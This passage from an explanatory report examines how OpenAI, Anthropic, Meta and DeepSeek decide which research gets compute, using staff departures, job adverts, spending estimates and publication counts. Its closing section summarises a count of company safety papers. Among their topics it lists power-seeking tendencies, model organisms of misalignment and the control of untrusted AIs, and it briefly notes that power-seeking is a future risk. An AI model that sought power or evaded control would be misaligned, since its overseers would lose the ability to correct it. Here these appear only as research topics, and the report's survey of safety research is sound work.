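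The Financial Times linked two other departures to the same change of strategy, though neither was simply about refused compute. Andrea Vallone's job was to protect the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT, which people familiar with her exit called an "impossible" mission. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

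### What leaders say they look for

Chen said OpenAI looks for ways to scale its main line of work and for new bets with "either different scaling properties or more aggressive scaling properties". A leader who applied this rule consistently would keep the new method from the earlier example, because its errors fall faster as compute grows. According to Chiang's summary, Pachocki also favours the most scalable methods, even when another use of the chips would be more efficient at the time.

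A researcher can't show how well a method scales without testing it at several sizes, so she needs a fair amount of compute before she can make the case for a large amount. The flexible pools that Chen gives his managers could supply the compute for these tests, and he said managers can also "kind of fudge with the allocations that we prescribe". Her chances of getting it may then depend on whether her own manager likes the idea.

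Chen also thinks there are "probably not that many" new bets left to make. He expects AI models to produce more of the innovations themselves soon, so the question is whether there are big ideas to find before then. OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated researcher by March 2028. By this reasoning, even a sound idea is a poor investment if it needs four years of human work.

McGrew gave another reason to concentrate on a few large bets. He believes that Transformers, large-scale pre-training and reasoning will still look like the fundamental concepts in 2035, and that the remaining work is scaling and hard refinement. "I kind of hope I'm wrong," he added. If he is wrong and the field still lacks a basic idea, a lab that puts nearly all its resources into refining the known ones is unlikely to find it first.

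Leaders also influence research by choosing tests. Chen said that he and Pachocki work a lot on steering which evaluations the company develops, because every capability needs a test. For years mathematics was a "north star", Pachocki said in the April interview. It's easy to tell whether a model has solved a maths problem, and the problems can get almost arbitrarily hard. Now that models have reached many of those mathematical goals, he wants to focus on how useful they are in the real world, especially for research.

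A researcher can therefore choose her own method and still work towards a target her leaders set. If her method improves something the tests don't measure, it will look like a failure. Chen likes the idea of having one team write the tests and another improve the models, so that nobody benefits from making the tests easy.

Once leaders have picked a bet, they have to persuade people to join it. McGrew said a manager sometimes has to ask a researcher to give up a project she cares about, or to share credit for a breakthrough she knows she could reach alone. He found this harder in research than in engineering, where people assume they are building one product together. Researchers often come from academia, where they fight over who will be first author. OpenAI got around this for a while by naming the company as first author on some papers. McGrew never found a general solution. He had to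 keep trying to work out what each person wanted to create and to fit those wishes into one larger project.

### The end of the side projects

In March 2026 OpenAI shut down Sora. Three months earlier, Simo had cited it as an example of how products grow out of research. Sora had started as a way to understand physics, she wrote, and the idea for an app came later, when people at the company saw the videos Sora 2 could make.

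The next month OpenAI began to absorb OpenAI for Science, a group that built tools for scientists, into its other research teams. The Indian Express (2026) reported that Kevin Weil, who had led the group, and Bill Peebles, the researcher behind Sora, announced on 17 April that they were leaving. OpenAI had also halted a checkout feature and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. It had just raised $122 billion and was preparing for a possible stock-market listing.

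Only some of these decisions are useful evidence about research. A checkout feature is a product, and the work on science evidently continued, since OpenAI had released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, a few days before Weil's announcement. Sora is the clearest loss because it was a line of research as well as an app. French-Owen had admired OpenAI's ability to change direction "on a dime", but these changes are presumably less welcome to the people whose projects are dropped.

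"Cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term," Peebles wrote in a post about his departure. He probably meant variety in a loose sense, but entropy also has a precise definition. If project i gets a share pᵢ of the compute, the entropy of the portfolio in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and 2 to the power H is the number of equally sized projects that would have the same entropy. For the invented lab with 300 projects and 15 large bets, H is about 5.48, which corresponds to about 45 equal projects. Even this may overstate the variety, because the formula takes no account of how similar the projects are. Three hundred ways to improve a language model would get the same score as 300 unrelated ideas.

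OpenAI's history partly supports Peebles. If the company had put everyone on Dota, Radford might never have had the chance to try out Transformers. But "the only way" is too strong, because OpenAI then built GPT-3 by concentrating its resources, which Luan thinks is how it beat Google. Luan's approach needs many small, early projects as well as a few large ones. Sora was well past the early stage by 2026, so closing it may have freed chips without stopping anyone from trying a new idea. Cutting the small, early projects would do more damage, but Chen says OpenAI still has hundreds of them.

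While OpenAI narrows its large bets, small projects are probably getting easier to start. Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from OpenAI on its researchers' use of coding agents, in which the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June. As researchers start more small projects, more of these projects will compete to become one of the few large bets. The company's safety-related training pauses that summer delayed even some of the work its leaders had already chosen.

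## Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek

Google and OpenAI eventually concentrated their chips on a few large efforts, and some researchers left because they couldn't get enough of them for other work. Three other labs took different approaches. By 2024, Anthropic was telling applicants that it worked on only a few big projects. Meta funded a long-term research laboratory for almost 12 years and then cut its staff. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of a hedge fund, let anyone start an experiment on its main cluster without asking permission.

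For each lab, this section covers who proposes projects, who allocates the chips, what happens to work outside its main line of research, and what has changed since 2025. Anthropic is the hardest to judge, because a lab's recruitment pages show its ideals better than they show which projects it turns down.

### Anthropic: a few large efforts

Anthropic tells applicants on its job board that the AI research with the highest impact "will be big science", a term usually used for projects like particle accelerators, which need large teams and expensive shared equipment. The company says it works as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". In the version of this text on its own website, Anthropic contrasts this approach with work on "smaller and more specific puzzles".

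Anthropic's job advert *Research Scientist* used the same wording for this policy in May 2024, and the company was still using it in June 2026. The policy may be older than Anthropic, whose head, Dario Amodei, was at OpenAI when the long-term plan took shape there after GPT-3. Recruitment text can stay on a website long after the practice has changed, so the unchanged wording shows only that Anthropic's stated policy has stayed the same.

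Researchers at Anthropic can apparently start small projects themselves. In an advert for its pre-training team, the company expects new staff to "independently lead small research projects" and join larger ones. Lena could probably run her two small models on that team, much as she could at OpenAI.

Most of the larger work seems to focus on Anthropic's own Claude models. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model produces its answers, could in principle study any model with public parameters. But Anthropic tells applicants for its interpretability team that they will help make Anthropic's models safer and that the team has a joint project with Pretraining on model architectures. It also wants people who enjoy "team science".

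There is one clue about how the company selects projects. On a careers page from July 2025, Anthropic's *Join the team*, the company describes a team that "collectively forecasts the impact and tractability of research ideas". Suppose ten people forecast whether Lena's idea will work. Nine of them say 5% and Lena says 60%. The average is

(9 × 0.05 + 0.60) / 10 = 0.105,

or 10.5%. A safer project that all ten rate at 50% would beat hers unless success with hers would be nearly five times as valuable. If Lena is right about her chances, the group has rejected the better project. If she is too optimistic about her own idea, as many researchers presumably are, the group has saved some chips. Under Google Brain's old credit system, she could have ignored the other nine.

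Anthropic may not average its forecasts like this, and a few senior people may make the final choice regardless of the forecasts. The job adverts also don't say who allocates the chips, which matters more than anything they do say. A company has little reason to tell applicants how often it turns projects down, so it is unclear how much freedom an Anthropic researcher has once a project grows beyond a small test.

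Researchers whose projects serve none of the large efforts presumably have to keep them small. But they knew about the policy when they applied, and people who wanted to work on their own questions may never have applied. This could spare Anthropic some of the arguments other labs have had, even if its researchers have no more freedom than those elsewhere. Meta had recruited its best-known researcher on very different terms.

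### Meta: the end of FAIR's independence

Yann LeCun joined Facebook, as Meta was then called, in December 2013 as the founding director of FAIR, its lab for fundamental AI research, according to Fortune (2025). He had worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, perhaps the most famous example of open-ended research inside a company. Facebook gave him unusual freedom and did not immediately press him to develop a profitable product, according to Inc.'s *Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Researcher Goes Scorched Earth on Meta* (2026). He recalled that "money was clearly not going to be a problem".

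LeCun was describing his freedom as a director, and a junior researcher at FAIR may have had less. LeCun's account also leaves out how the lab divided its chips. But FAIR's researchers could work on questions that no product team was asking, because the rest of the company funded the lab.

The arrangement depended on the continued support of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In April 2025 Meta released its flagship language model, Llama 4, which was poorly received. LeCun later admitted that the published test results had been misleading, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Several senior staff left. In June, according to Parameter, Meta reorganised its AI work and made FAIR part of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

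Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, to lead the division. The deal cost Meta $14.3 billion. Zuckerberg had decided that Meta was behind its competitors, according to the Financial Times' *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to exit*, and he turned away from FAIR's longer-term research to release models and products faster. LeCun, who had reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox, now reported to Wang (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

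On 22 October Meta announced about 600 job cuts across three of the division's four teams, those for research, products and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025). Wang did not cut the fourth, TBD Lab, where several dozen researchers, including many of the company's expensive new recruits, were working on Meta's next models. Meta was still hiring for that team. The 600 cuts are a total for all three teams, so they don't show how many jobs FAIR lost.

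Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) quoted a memo in which Wang explained the cuts. With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have more responsibility. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk. Halving a team from forty people to twenty therefore cuts the number of pairs by about three quarters, from 780 to 190.

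Some of those conversations are useful, though, as when Brain's researchers pooled their credits. In a small team, a researcher with an unusual idea has fewer potential supporters and depends more on the person in charge.

Wang's argument also fits the product and infrastructure teams better than FAIR. People who disagree about the next Llama may well slow it down, but a FAIR researcher working on a question that might become useful in ten years doesn't need to be part of those discussions, so cutting that job wouldn't speed them up. The Financial Times' explanation, that Zuckerberg no longer wanted to wait for long-term research, accounts for the cuts at FAIR more directly.

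Meta had enough money to keep FAIR as it was and still spend heavily on TBD Lab. It had promised $72 billion of AI investment for 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and had arranged $27 billion of financing for its largest data centre the day before the announcement. Zuckerberg and Wang evidently thought that the people, the chips or their own attention would do more good elsewhere.

LeCun told colleagues in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company. He told the Financial Times, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." He granted that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know, but complained that Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research" (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*). He also thought Wang didn't know what would attract researchers or put them off.

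LeCun also disagreed with Meta and most of the industry about the technology. He argues that companies are heading for a "dead end" by concentrating on large language models and should look for designs that better understand the physical world, according to NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). His disagreement resembles Jerry Tworek's dispute at OpenAI over continual learning.

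A less controlling boss would have resolved LeCun's complaint about Wang, but not the argument about language models. LeCun could have been free to write papers about another kind of model and still lacked the large share of Meta's chips needed to build one. He might have objected just as strongly to an experienced research head who committed Meta entirely to language models. LeCun's new company also gives him a reason to call its rivals' approach a dead end, although he had been saying similar things for years.

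Meta also has a reasonable case for cutting back long-term research, since it had a weak flagship model after giving its long-term researchers unusual freedom for more than a decade. But that doesn't show that FAIR's freedom caused the weakness. Llama 4 was a product with a deadline, and the staff who built it had presumably been under much more pressure than LeCun. Zuckerberg may have cut back long-term research because of a failure elsewhere in the company.

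### DeepSeek: experiments without approval

DeepSeek also began with a rich patron. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models and had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2023 he founded DeepSeek to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. He told Lily Yu (于, 2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, that copying published models would be cheap, while research needed many experiments and comparisons and therefore more chips. Venture capitalists wanted a product and a way to get their money out, so High-Flyer funded DeepSeek.

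Liang said that innovation needed as little management as possible, and that good recruits developed best when given something important to do and left alone. He said High-Flyer had no KPIs (numerical performance targets for staff). His main example was that the fund didn't judge its sales team by the orders they brought in, so the interview is better evidence of his general outlook than of how DeepSeek's first researchers worked.

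In a July 2024 interview, published in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said DeepSeek was "still entirely bottom-up". It generally didn't define roles in advance, and people who noticed a problem discussed it with whoever was interested. Anyone could use chips on the training cluster at any time without approval. When an idea showed promise, the company allocated resources to it from the top down.

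Multi-head latent attention, or MLA, came about in this way. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text when it produces the next token. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token. It stores a separate pair for each of many "heads", which process the text in parallel. With 16 heads and 128 numbers in every list, one layer of the model needs

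2 × 16 × 128 = 4,096 numbers per token.

MLA instead stores one compressed list, from which the model can recover the keys and values for all the heads. If the list has 400 numbers, this memory falls to about a tenth. These sizes are invented, but according to the interviewer's introduction, MLA uses 5–13% of the memory that the usual design needs.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that multi-head latent attention (MLA) began with a young researcher who had been summarising how attention mechanisms had developed and "just thought to design an alternative". DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting the idea to work. MLA helped DeepSeek offer its V2 model in 2024 at about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo, which set off a price war in China.

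An AI researcher told the interviewer that most companies would have rejected an idea like MLA at the decision stage, because few people had the confidence to change the attention mechanism. At DeepSeek, nobody had to approve the idea before the first test, but somebody later had to choose it over other ideas and give it a team. Liang had reason to favor it, because he wanted cheaper models and US export restrictions kept him from buying all the chips he needed. He might have been less receptive to a young researcher whose idea required ten times as many chips. Liang also didn't say how many other ideas got a team and failed.

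DeepSeek has since grown to about 200 people, more than half of them researchers. labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unofficial summary of an article in the Chinese outlet LatePost, describes three main groups, for model architecture, infrastructure and data, with a few dozen people in each. The boundaries between groups are loose, and most weekly meetings are open to members of other teams. The researchers all hold the same rank below Liang, who attends every team's meetings.

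His presence probably influences researchers' choice of projects more than the flat structure suggests, partly because he owns most of DeepSeek. The summary compares him to an academic adviser. Even when doctoral students are free to choose their topics, they usually know which ones excite their adviser.

Liang described a more mixed system to investors in 2026, if a leaked Chinese transcript published by Gelonghui is accurate. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China's bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026) reports that attendees told Bloomberg about a four-hour meeting and quoted one line that also appears in the transcript. This makes the transcript more credible but doesn't verify every number in it.

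In the transcript, Liang says that some of DeepSeek's work comes from the top, such as the release of its V4 model, for which everyone had to take on a part. Staff call this "proper work", and he would like it to fill no more than half of anyone's time. In the other half, they explore whatever they think is important, without targets. Some people consider DeepSeek top-down and others bottom-up, and he thinks both are right. He also says that he can push a plan through only when there is already a consensus for it.

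The rule about chips sounds tighter than it did in 2024. Staff can pursue their own projects if the company has enough compute, but all except those that need very little require coordination. Liang put DeepSeek's stock at the equivalent of roughly 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That is far below the 50,000 or more that the analyst Dylan Patel had guessed in ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview. Liang said the shortage limited how many experiments his researchers could run, and even how much they could learn.

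Letting researchers spend half their time on their own ideas also doesn't give those ideas half of the chips. Suppose a large training run takes 16,000 of the 20,000 chips. If 100 researchers shared the rest equally, each would have 40. A researcher with an idea about data could do a lot with 40 chips, but one with a new design for large models might spend her free half of the week waiting for more.

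So the practice seems to have survived in part. It may never have been as pure as Liang made it sound in 2024, since DeepSeek already had to coordinate people to finish V2. Reports from later in 2026 support the claim that it still has no numerical targets. In August, Royle (2026) reported that Liang had again said his staff had no KPIs and no overtime. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s founder says his workers have no KPIs and no overtime*, he said this in a leaked internal discussion, where he had less reason to impress investors.

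DeepSeek pursues some research outside its main line of work but rules out other projects. According to the labindex summary, it has explored turning text into images before a model reads it, and has consulted neuroscientists about mechanisms closer to the human brain. Both are unusual choices for a small lab with too few chips. But in the transcript Liang says the company won't work on video generation or world models (systems that learn how an environment behaves), because neither is on his path to AGI at present. LeCun might therefore have had trouble getting chips for his preferred research at DeepSeek too.

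At least four core researchers left DeepSeek in 2025 and early 2026 despite the freedom they had there. One was Guo Daya, a main author of its R1 model. ByteDance hired him for a package that could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, according to a LatePost report relayed in Bingyan Wang's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (2026). Pay that high could explain his move even if he was happy with how DeepSeek chose its projects. Liang told investors that keeping his team together was the company's one essential interest, and that share options from its first outside funding had made this easier.

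### Size, revenue and scarce chips

Of the three labs, DeepSeek has the fewest people and the most trouble buying chips, yet its researchers seem to have the most freedom. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of top-down project choice, that labs centralise when chips run short. Meta's cuts to FAIR are also evidence against it, because the company was spending tens of billions of dollars on AI at the time.

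Money looks more important, since the labs that gave researchers the most freedom, FAIR and DeepSeek, didn't have to support themselves. Facebook's other businesses paid for FAIR, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek. Anthropic never had such a patron and had to raise money and sell its models. But its policy of a few large efforts could just as easily come from Amodei's views about how AI advances. And in 2025 Zuckerberg changed his mind about what he was paying for at FAIR because Meta was losing to its competitors, not because FAIR suddenly had to support itself.

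A researcher might try to separate the causes by writing

freedom = a + b × size + c × revenue pressure + d × chip scarcity,

where a, b, c and d are unknown. Even if someone could measure freedom on a sensible scale, three labs would give three equations for four unknowns. Infinitely many combinations would fit perfectly, including some in which chip scarcity has no effect and others in which it explains nearly everything. The equation also leaves out the beliefs of the person in charge, which may matter more than any of the three causes.

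Following each lab over time gives more observations, but the causes tend to change together, and different causes can have the same effect. In a hypothetical lab with 2,000 free chips, 100 researchers each want 100 chips on one day in ten, independently of one another. The lab can run 20 experiments at once, and on average only ten people want to run one. More than 20 people ask on about 0.08% of days, so the lab needs no approval process. If a training run takes half of the free chips, the lab has room for only ten experiments, and too many people ask on about 42% of days. If the lab instead keeps all 2,000 chips free but doubles its staff to 200, too many people ask on about 44% of days. Either way, somebody will soon have to decide who goes first, and a researcher can't tell from the queue alone whether staff growth or a shortage of chips caused it.

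DeepSeek is now changing in all of these respects. In June 2026 it took outside money for the first time, about $7.4 billion. Most of the investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and got no votes, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), so they have little direct power over its research. It raised nearly $16 billion more in October, as The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported. Liang's stake fell from about 82% to 67%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The company is preparing for a possible stock-market listing in 2027 and has begun hiring people to build agent products.

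Liang still has enough votes to protect the free half of his researchers' time, and the new money should buy more chips. If that half shrinks even though chips become easier to get, a chip shortage will be a poor explanation. The cause could instead be investors who expect revenue, a much larger staff or a change in Liang's own views.

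## What publications and computing budgets show

Most of the evidence so far came from people describing labs they had worked for or run. Computing bills and lists of papers don't depend on anyone's memory or reasons for leaving, but they don't show who chose the work.

### Where OpenAI's compute went in 2024

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. OpenAI owned few chips that year, so its payments to cloud providers cover nearly all the compute it used. According to documents seen by journalists, which OpenAI had shared with investors in September 2024, the year's spending was $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research.

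OpenAI spreads the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch guessed that this meant two years, so it counted the $1 billion charge as $2 billion of compute used. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch added the two together and got $5 billion for research and development (R&D).

It then estimated how much of this went to final training runs, meaning the runs that directly produced the models OpenAI released. The biggest was GPT-4.5. Epoch thought it had used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of those ranges give

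63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

Epoch knew less about the chips behind OpenAI's other models, so for these it started from the number of arithmetic operations:

cost = operations / (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within Epoch's range for GPT-4o, would need about 22 million chip-hours and cost about $45 million at $2 an hour. This assumes chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 25% utilisation, which is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves.

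All the final runs together came to about $500 million, a tenth of R&D.

| Use of OpenAI's compute, 2024 | Estimated spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| All other R&D | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

Some of the estimate's inputs are uncertain. The documents predate the end of 2024, so their fourth-quarter figures are projections, and the two-year accounting period is a guess. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, R&D spending comes to $6 billion and final training runs make up about 8% of it. These uncertainties are unlikely to change the general result. Even if GPT-4.5's training used the most chips, the most days and the highest price in Epoch's ranges, it cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of R&D spending. The estimate is also consistent with Mark Chen's remark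 that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the final model.

### Newer figures

Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) applied Epoch's method to both companies. Final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with just under 10% at OpenAI. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. In the year Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million.

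MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video experiments.

Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies about whether those behind the frontier copy what works and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this idea, since Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to learn from, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu also point out that these are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and people stop to debug them, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

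For 2025, Epoch AI has divided OpenAI's compute only into R&D and inference, which were roughly equal according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute that year at $16.3 billion, so R&D took about $8 billion. R&D's share of the compute had fallen from around three quarters to half, but spending on it had grown by more than 50%. This may help explain how OpenAI's staff could complain that ChatGPT was taking over while Chen insisted that the company was investing heavily in research.

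Anthropic, by contrast, appears to have increased the share of its compute spending that goes to research and other internal uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which examined the prospectus for the company's planned stock-market listing, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The outlet estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, up from about 52% a year earlier. Not all of that is research, because the company's own use of Claude includes tasks such as writing code for a billing page.

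The prospectus can also be used to check estimates that rely on leaks. Epoch AI had estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion for R&D. The actual total was $7.33 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. An error of 7% is small for this kind of work and gives some reason to trust the OpenAI figures, which have a similar origin. However, the comparison tests only the total, not the division between R&D and inference.

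### Why a large experimental share doesn't show who chose

OpenAI's $4.5 billion is what remains after Epoch subtracts the final runs, so it doesn't measure how much freedom its researchers have. It includes small tests like Lena's, but also synthetic training data for the flagship and "derisking runs", which check that a planned large run will work. Leaders who have committed to a flagship will want the data and the derisking runs, whatever their researchers would prefer to study. A model that OpenAI trained at great expense and never released would also count, even if the chief executive had ordered it.

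Suppose the $4.5 billion paid for 10,000 small tests at $10,000 each, which researchers started without asking anyone, and 44 large ones at $100 million each, which leaders picked. Researchers would then have chosen more than 99% of the experiments but only about 2% of the spending. The lab would look bottom-up if measured by number of projects but top-down if measured by spending. Epoch's estimate would be the same if researchers had picked the 44 large tests as well.

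Final training runs also don't clearly show whether a project came from the company's roadmap or a researcher's own interests. DeepSeek's leaders decided what went into V2, but one of its most important parts began with a young researcher's idea.

Averages don't help much either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half was for R&D and was divided equally among about 500 researchers, the number Chen gave that year, each would have had the equivalent of around 1,700 H100s. Between 25 and 60 researchers could have pooled their shares to match the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. An individual share that size would have been extraordinary at Google Brain, yet in early 2026 people close to OpenAI described researchers who couldn't get enough compute to validate an idea. Large projects probably took most of the chips, and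 researchers' ambitions had probably grown along with the supply.

A log showing who proposed each computing job, who approved it and what it cost would be much better evidence. Labs presumably keep something like this, but they have little reason to publish it. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't disclose how it divides that compute.

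### What companies and universities write about

Papers at least show what people worked on. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A Narrowing of AI Research?*, analysed the text of AI preprints and found that the variety of topics had recently stopped growing. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than university papers but had more influence. Company researchers specialised in deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, which needs a lot of data and compute. They did less work on other methods, on ethical and social questions, and on uses such as health.

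Companies were also becoming more prominent in the field. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, found that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences had a co-author from industry in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose much faster, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. If companies study a narrower range of topics, their growing share of research may well narrow the field as a whole.

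Both studies describe years when Google Brain's researchers chose their own projects and Meta's FAIR had unusual freedom, so their findings are not evidence of top-down choice. Researchers at these labs had plenty of chips and data, and colleagues who cared about deep learning, so they may have converged on it without any instructions. Companies also chose whom to hire, and a lab that recruits 200 enthusiasts for one method will publish a narrow set of papers even if they are free to choose their projects.

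Both studies are dated, because their data end before ChatGPT's release. In a more recent comparison limited to safety and reliability research, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, had declined. We would expect roughly this pattern if research topics followed the work of launching models, but also if researchers found alignment interesting.

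Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, mapped a larger set of 3,555 papers up to July 2025. They compared AI safety with AI ethics, rather than companies with universities. Ethics papers mostly concerned injustice and harms that AI already causes, while safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. All the ethics papers came from the proceedings of that field's two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started from an existing collection and added work, including preprints, from 35 labs and individual researchers. A hand-picked list of labs and authors can easily miss a small group with unusual interests.

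Whether a paper counts as company or university research depends on the counting rule. Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind as her affiliations, while Gyevnár, the first author, lists only Carnegie Mellon. Their article would be included in a count of papers with any industry co-author, but not in a count based on the first author's affiliation.

### Papers that companies hold back

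Counts like these are becoming harder to interpret because companies have tightened their rules on publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made its internal review stricter and could hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Meta began requiring an extra review of FAIR papers in October that year, according to The Information.

Publication rules can distort counts of papers because they affect some topics more than others. A lab might complete 50 studies of language models and 50 of other subjects each year, and publish 40 of each. If it then decides that its language-model work is too valuable to share and publishes only 10 of those studies, language models fall from half of its papers to a fifth. To an outsider, the lab seems to have broadened its interests, although its researchers' work has not changed. Paper counts could therefore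 hide a real narrowing around a flagship model, or even make it look like broadening.

Publication delays cause a smaller error. If a lab starts delaying papers by six months in January, about half of the affected papers due out that year appear the next year instead, so the first year's count falls even if the lab suppresses nothing. Meta added the extra review in the same month as the job cuts, so either could explain any later fall in FAIR's output.

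Companies also withhold evidence about how they work. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping others go faster is serious, but an outsider would need similar details, about which projects produced the speedup, to judge how Anthropic chooses its projects.

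### Eighty safety papers

Companies may be less secretive about safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, because they gain little from hiding a method that makes everyone's models safer. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) counted the safety research published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists avoid paying for work the companies would do anyway.

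The researchers first drew up 11 approaches to safety from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. They then searched the companies' websites by hand and looked for preprints with safety-related words in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. This gave 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They assigned each paper to the one approach it fitted best, using a language model to check their judgement. The papers fell into nine of the 11 approaches.

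| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better use of people's judgements in training) | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model's internal workings) | 19 |
| Robustness (behaving well on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (systems that are safe by construction) | 2 |
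| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. Because unpublished work doesn't appear in the table, Delaney and colleagues also asked whether each approach would benefit a company by improving its reputation, making it easier to comply with regulation, or making its product more useful.

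Human feedback does well on all of these. Training on people's preferences makes a chatbot less likely to insult its users and much better at understanding what they want. But the 31 papers also include speculative ideas such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer techniques that become useful sooner. Research on power-seeking has weaker commercial support, because the danger lies mostly in future systems and a model that is less determined to reach its goals may also be worse at tasks such as running a supply chain.

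Interpretability is harder to explain commercially, because few customers notice it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it attracts technical recruits and may lead to better models, but they wonder whether it reflects Anthropic's own history and values. They credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers. (Their table lists 19. The 17 may predate their correction of a coding error that had wrongly excluded some papers.) If one company's convictions can lead it to produce so much of the second-largest group of papers, commercial incentives are a limited guide to what companies will study.

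The ranking reflects the safety research the companies chose to release, which only approximately matches the research they chose to do. Interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, but a paper on defending a model against attack may help attackers, so robustness may have received more work than its 10 papers suggest.

### What happened to the three neglected approaches

Delaney and colleagues identified model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as approaches that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to gain much more incentive to pursue. They warned that progress on these might be slow without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. They left the control of untrusted AIs off this list, although it had no papers either. Nobody seems to have repeated their count for later years, so newer papers can show that work on an approach has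 increased, but not what share of the total it now has.

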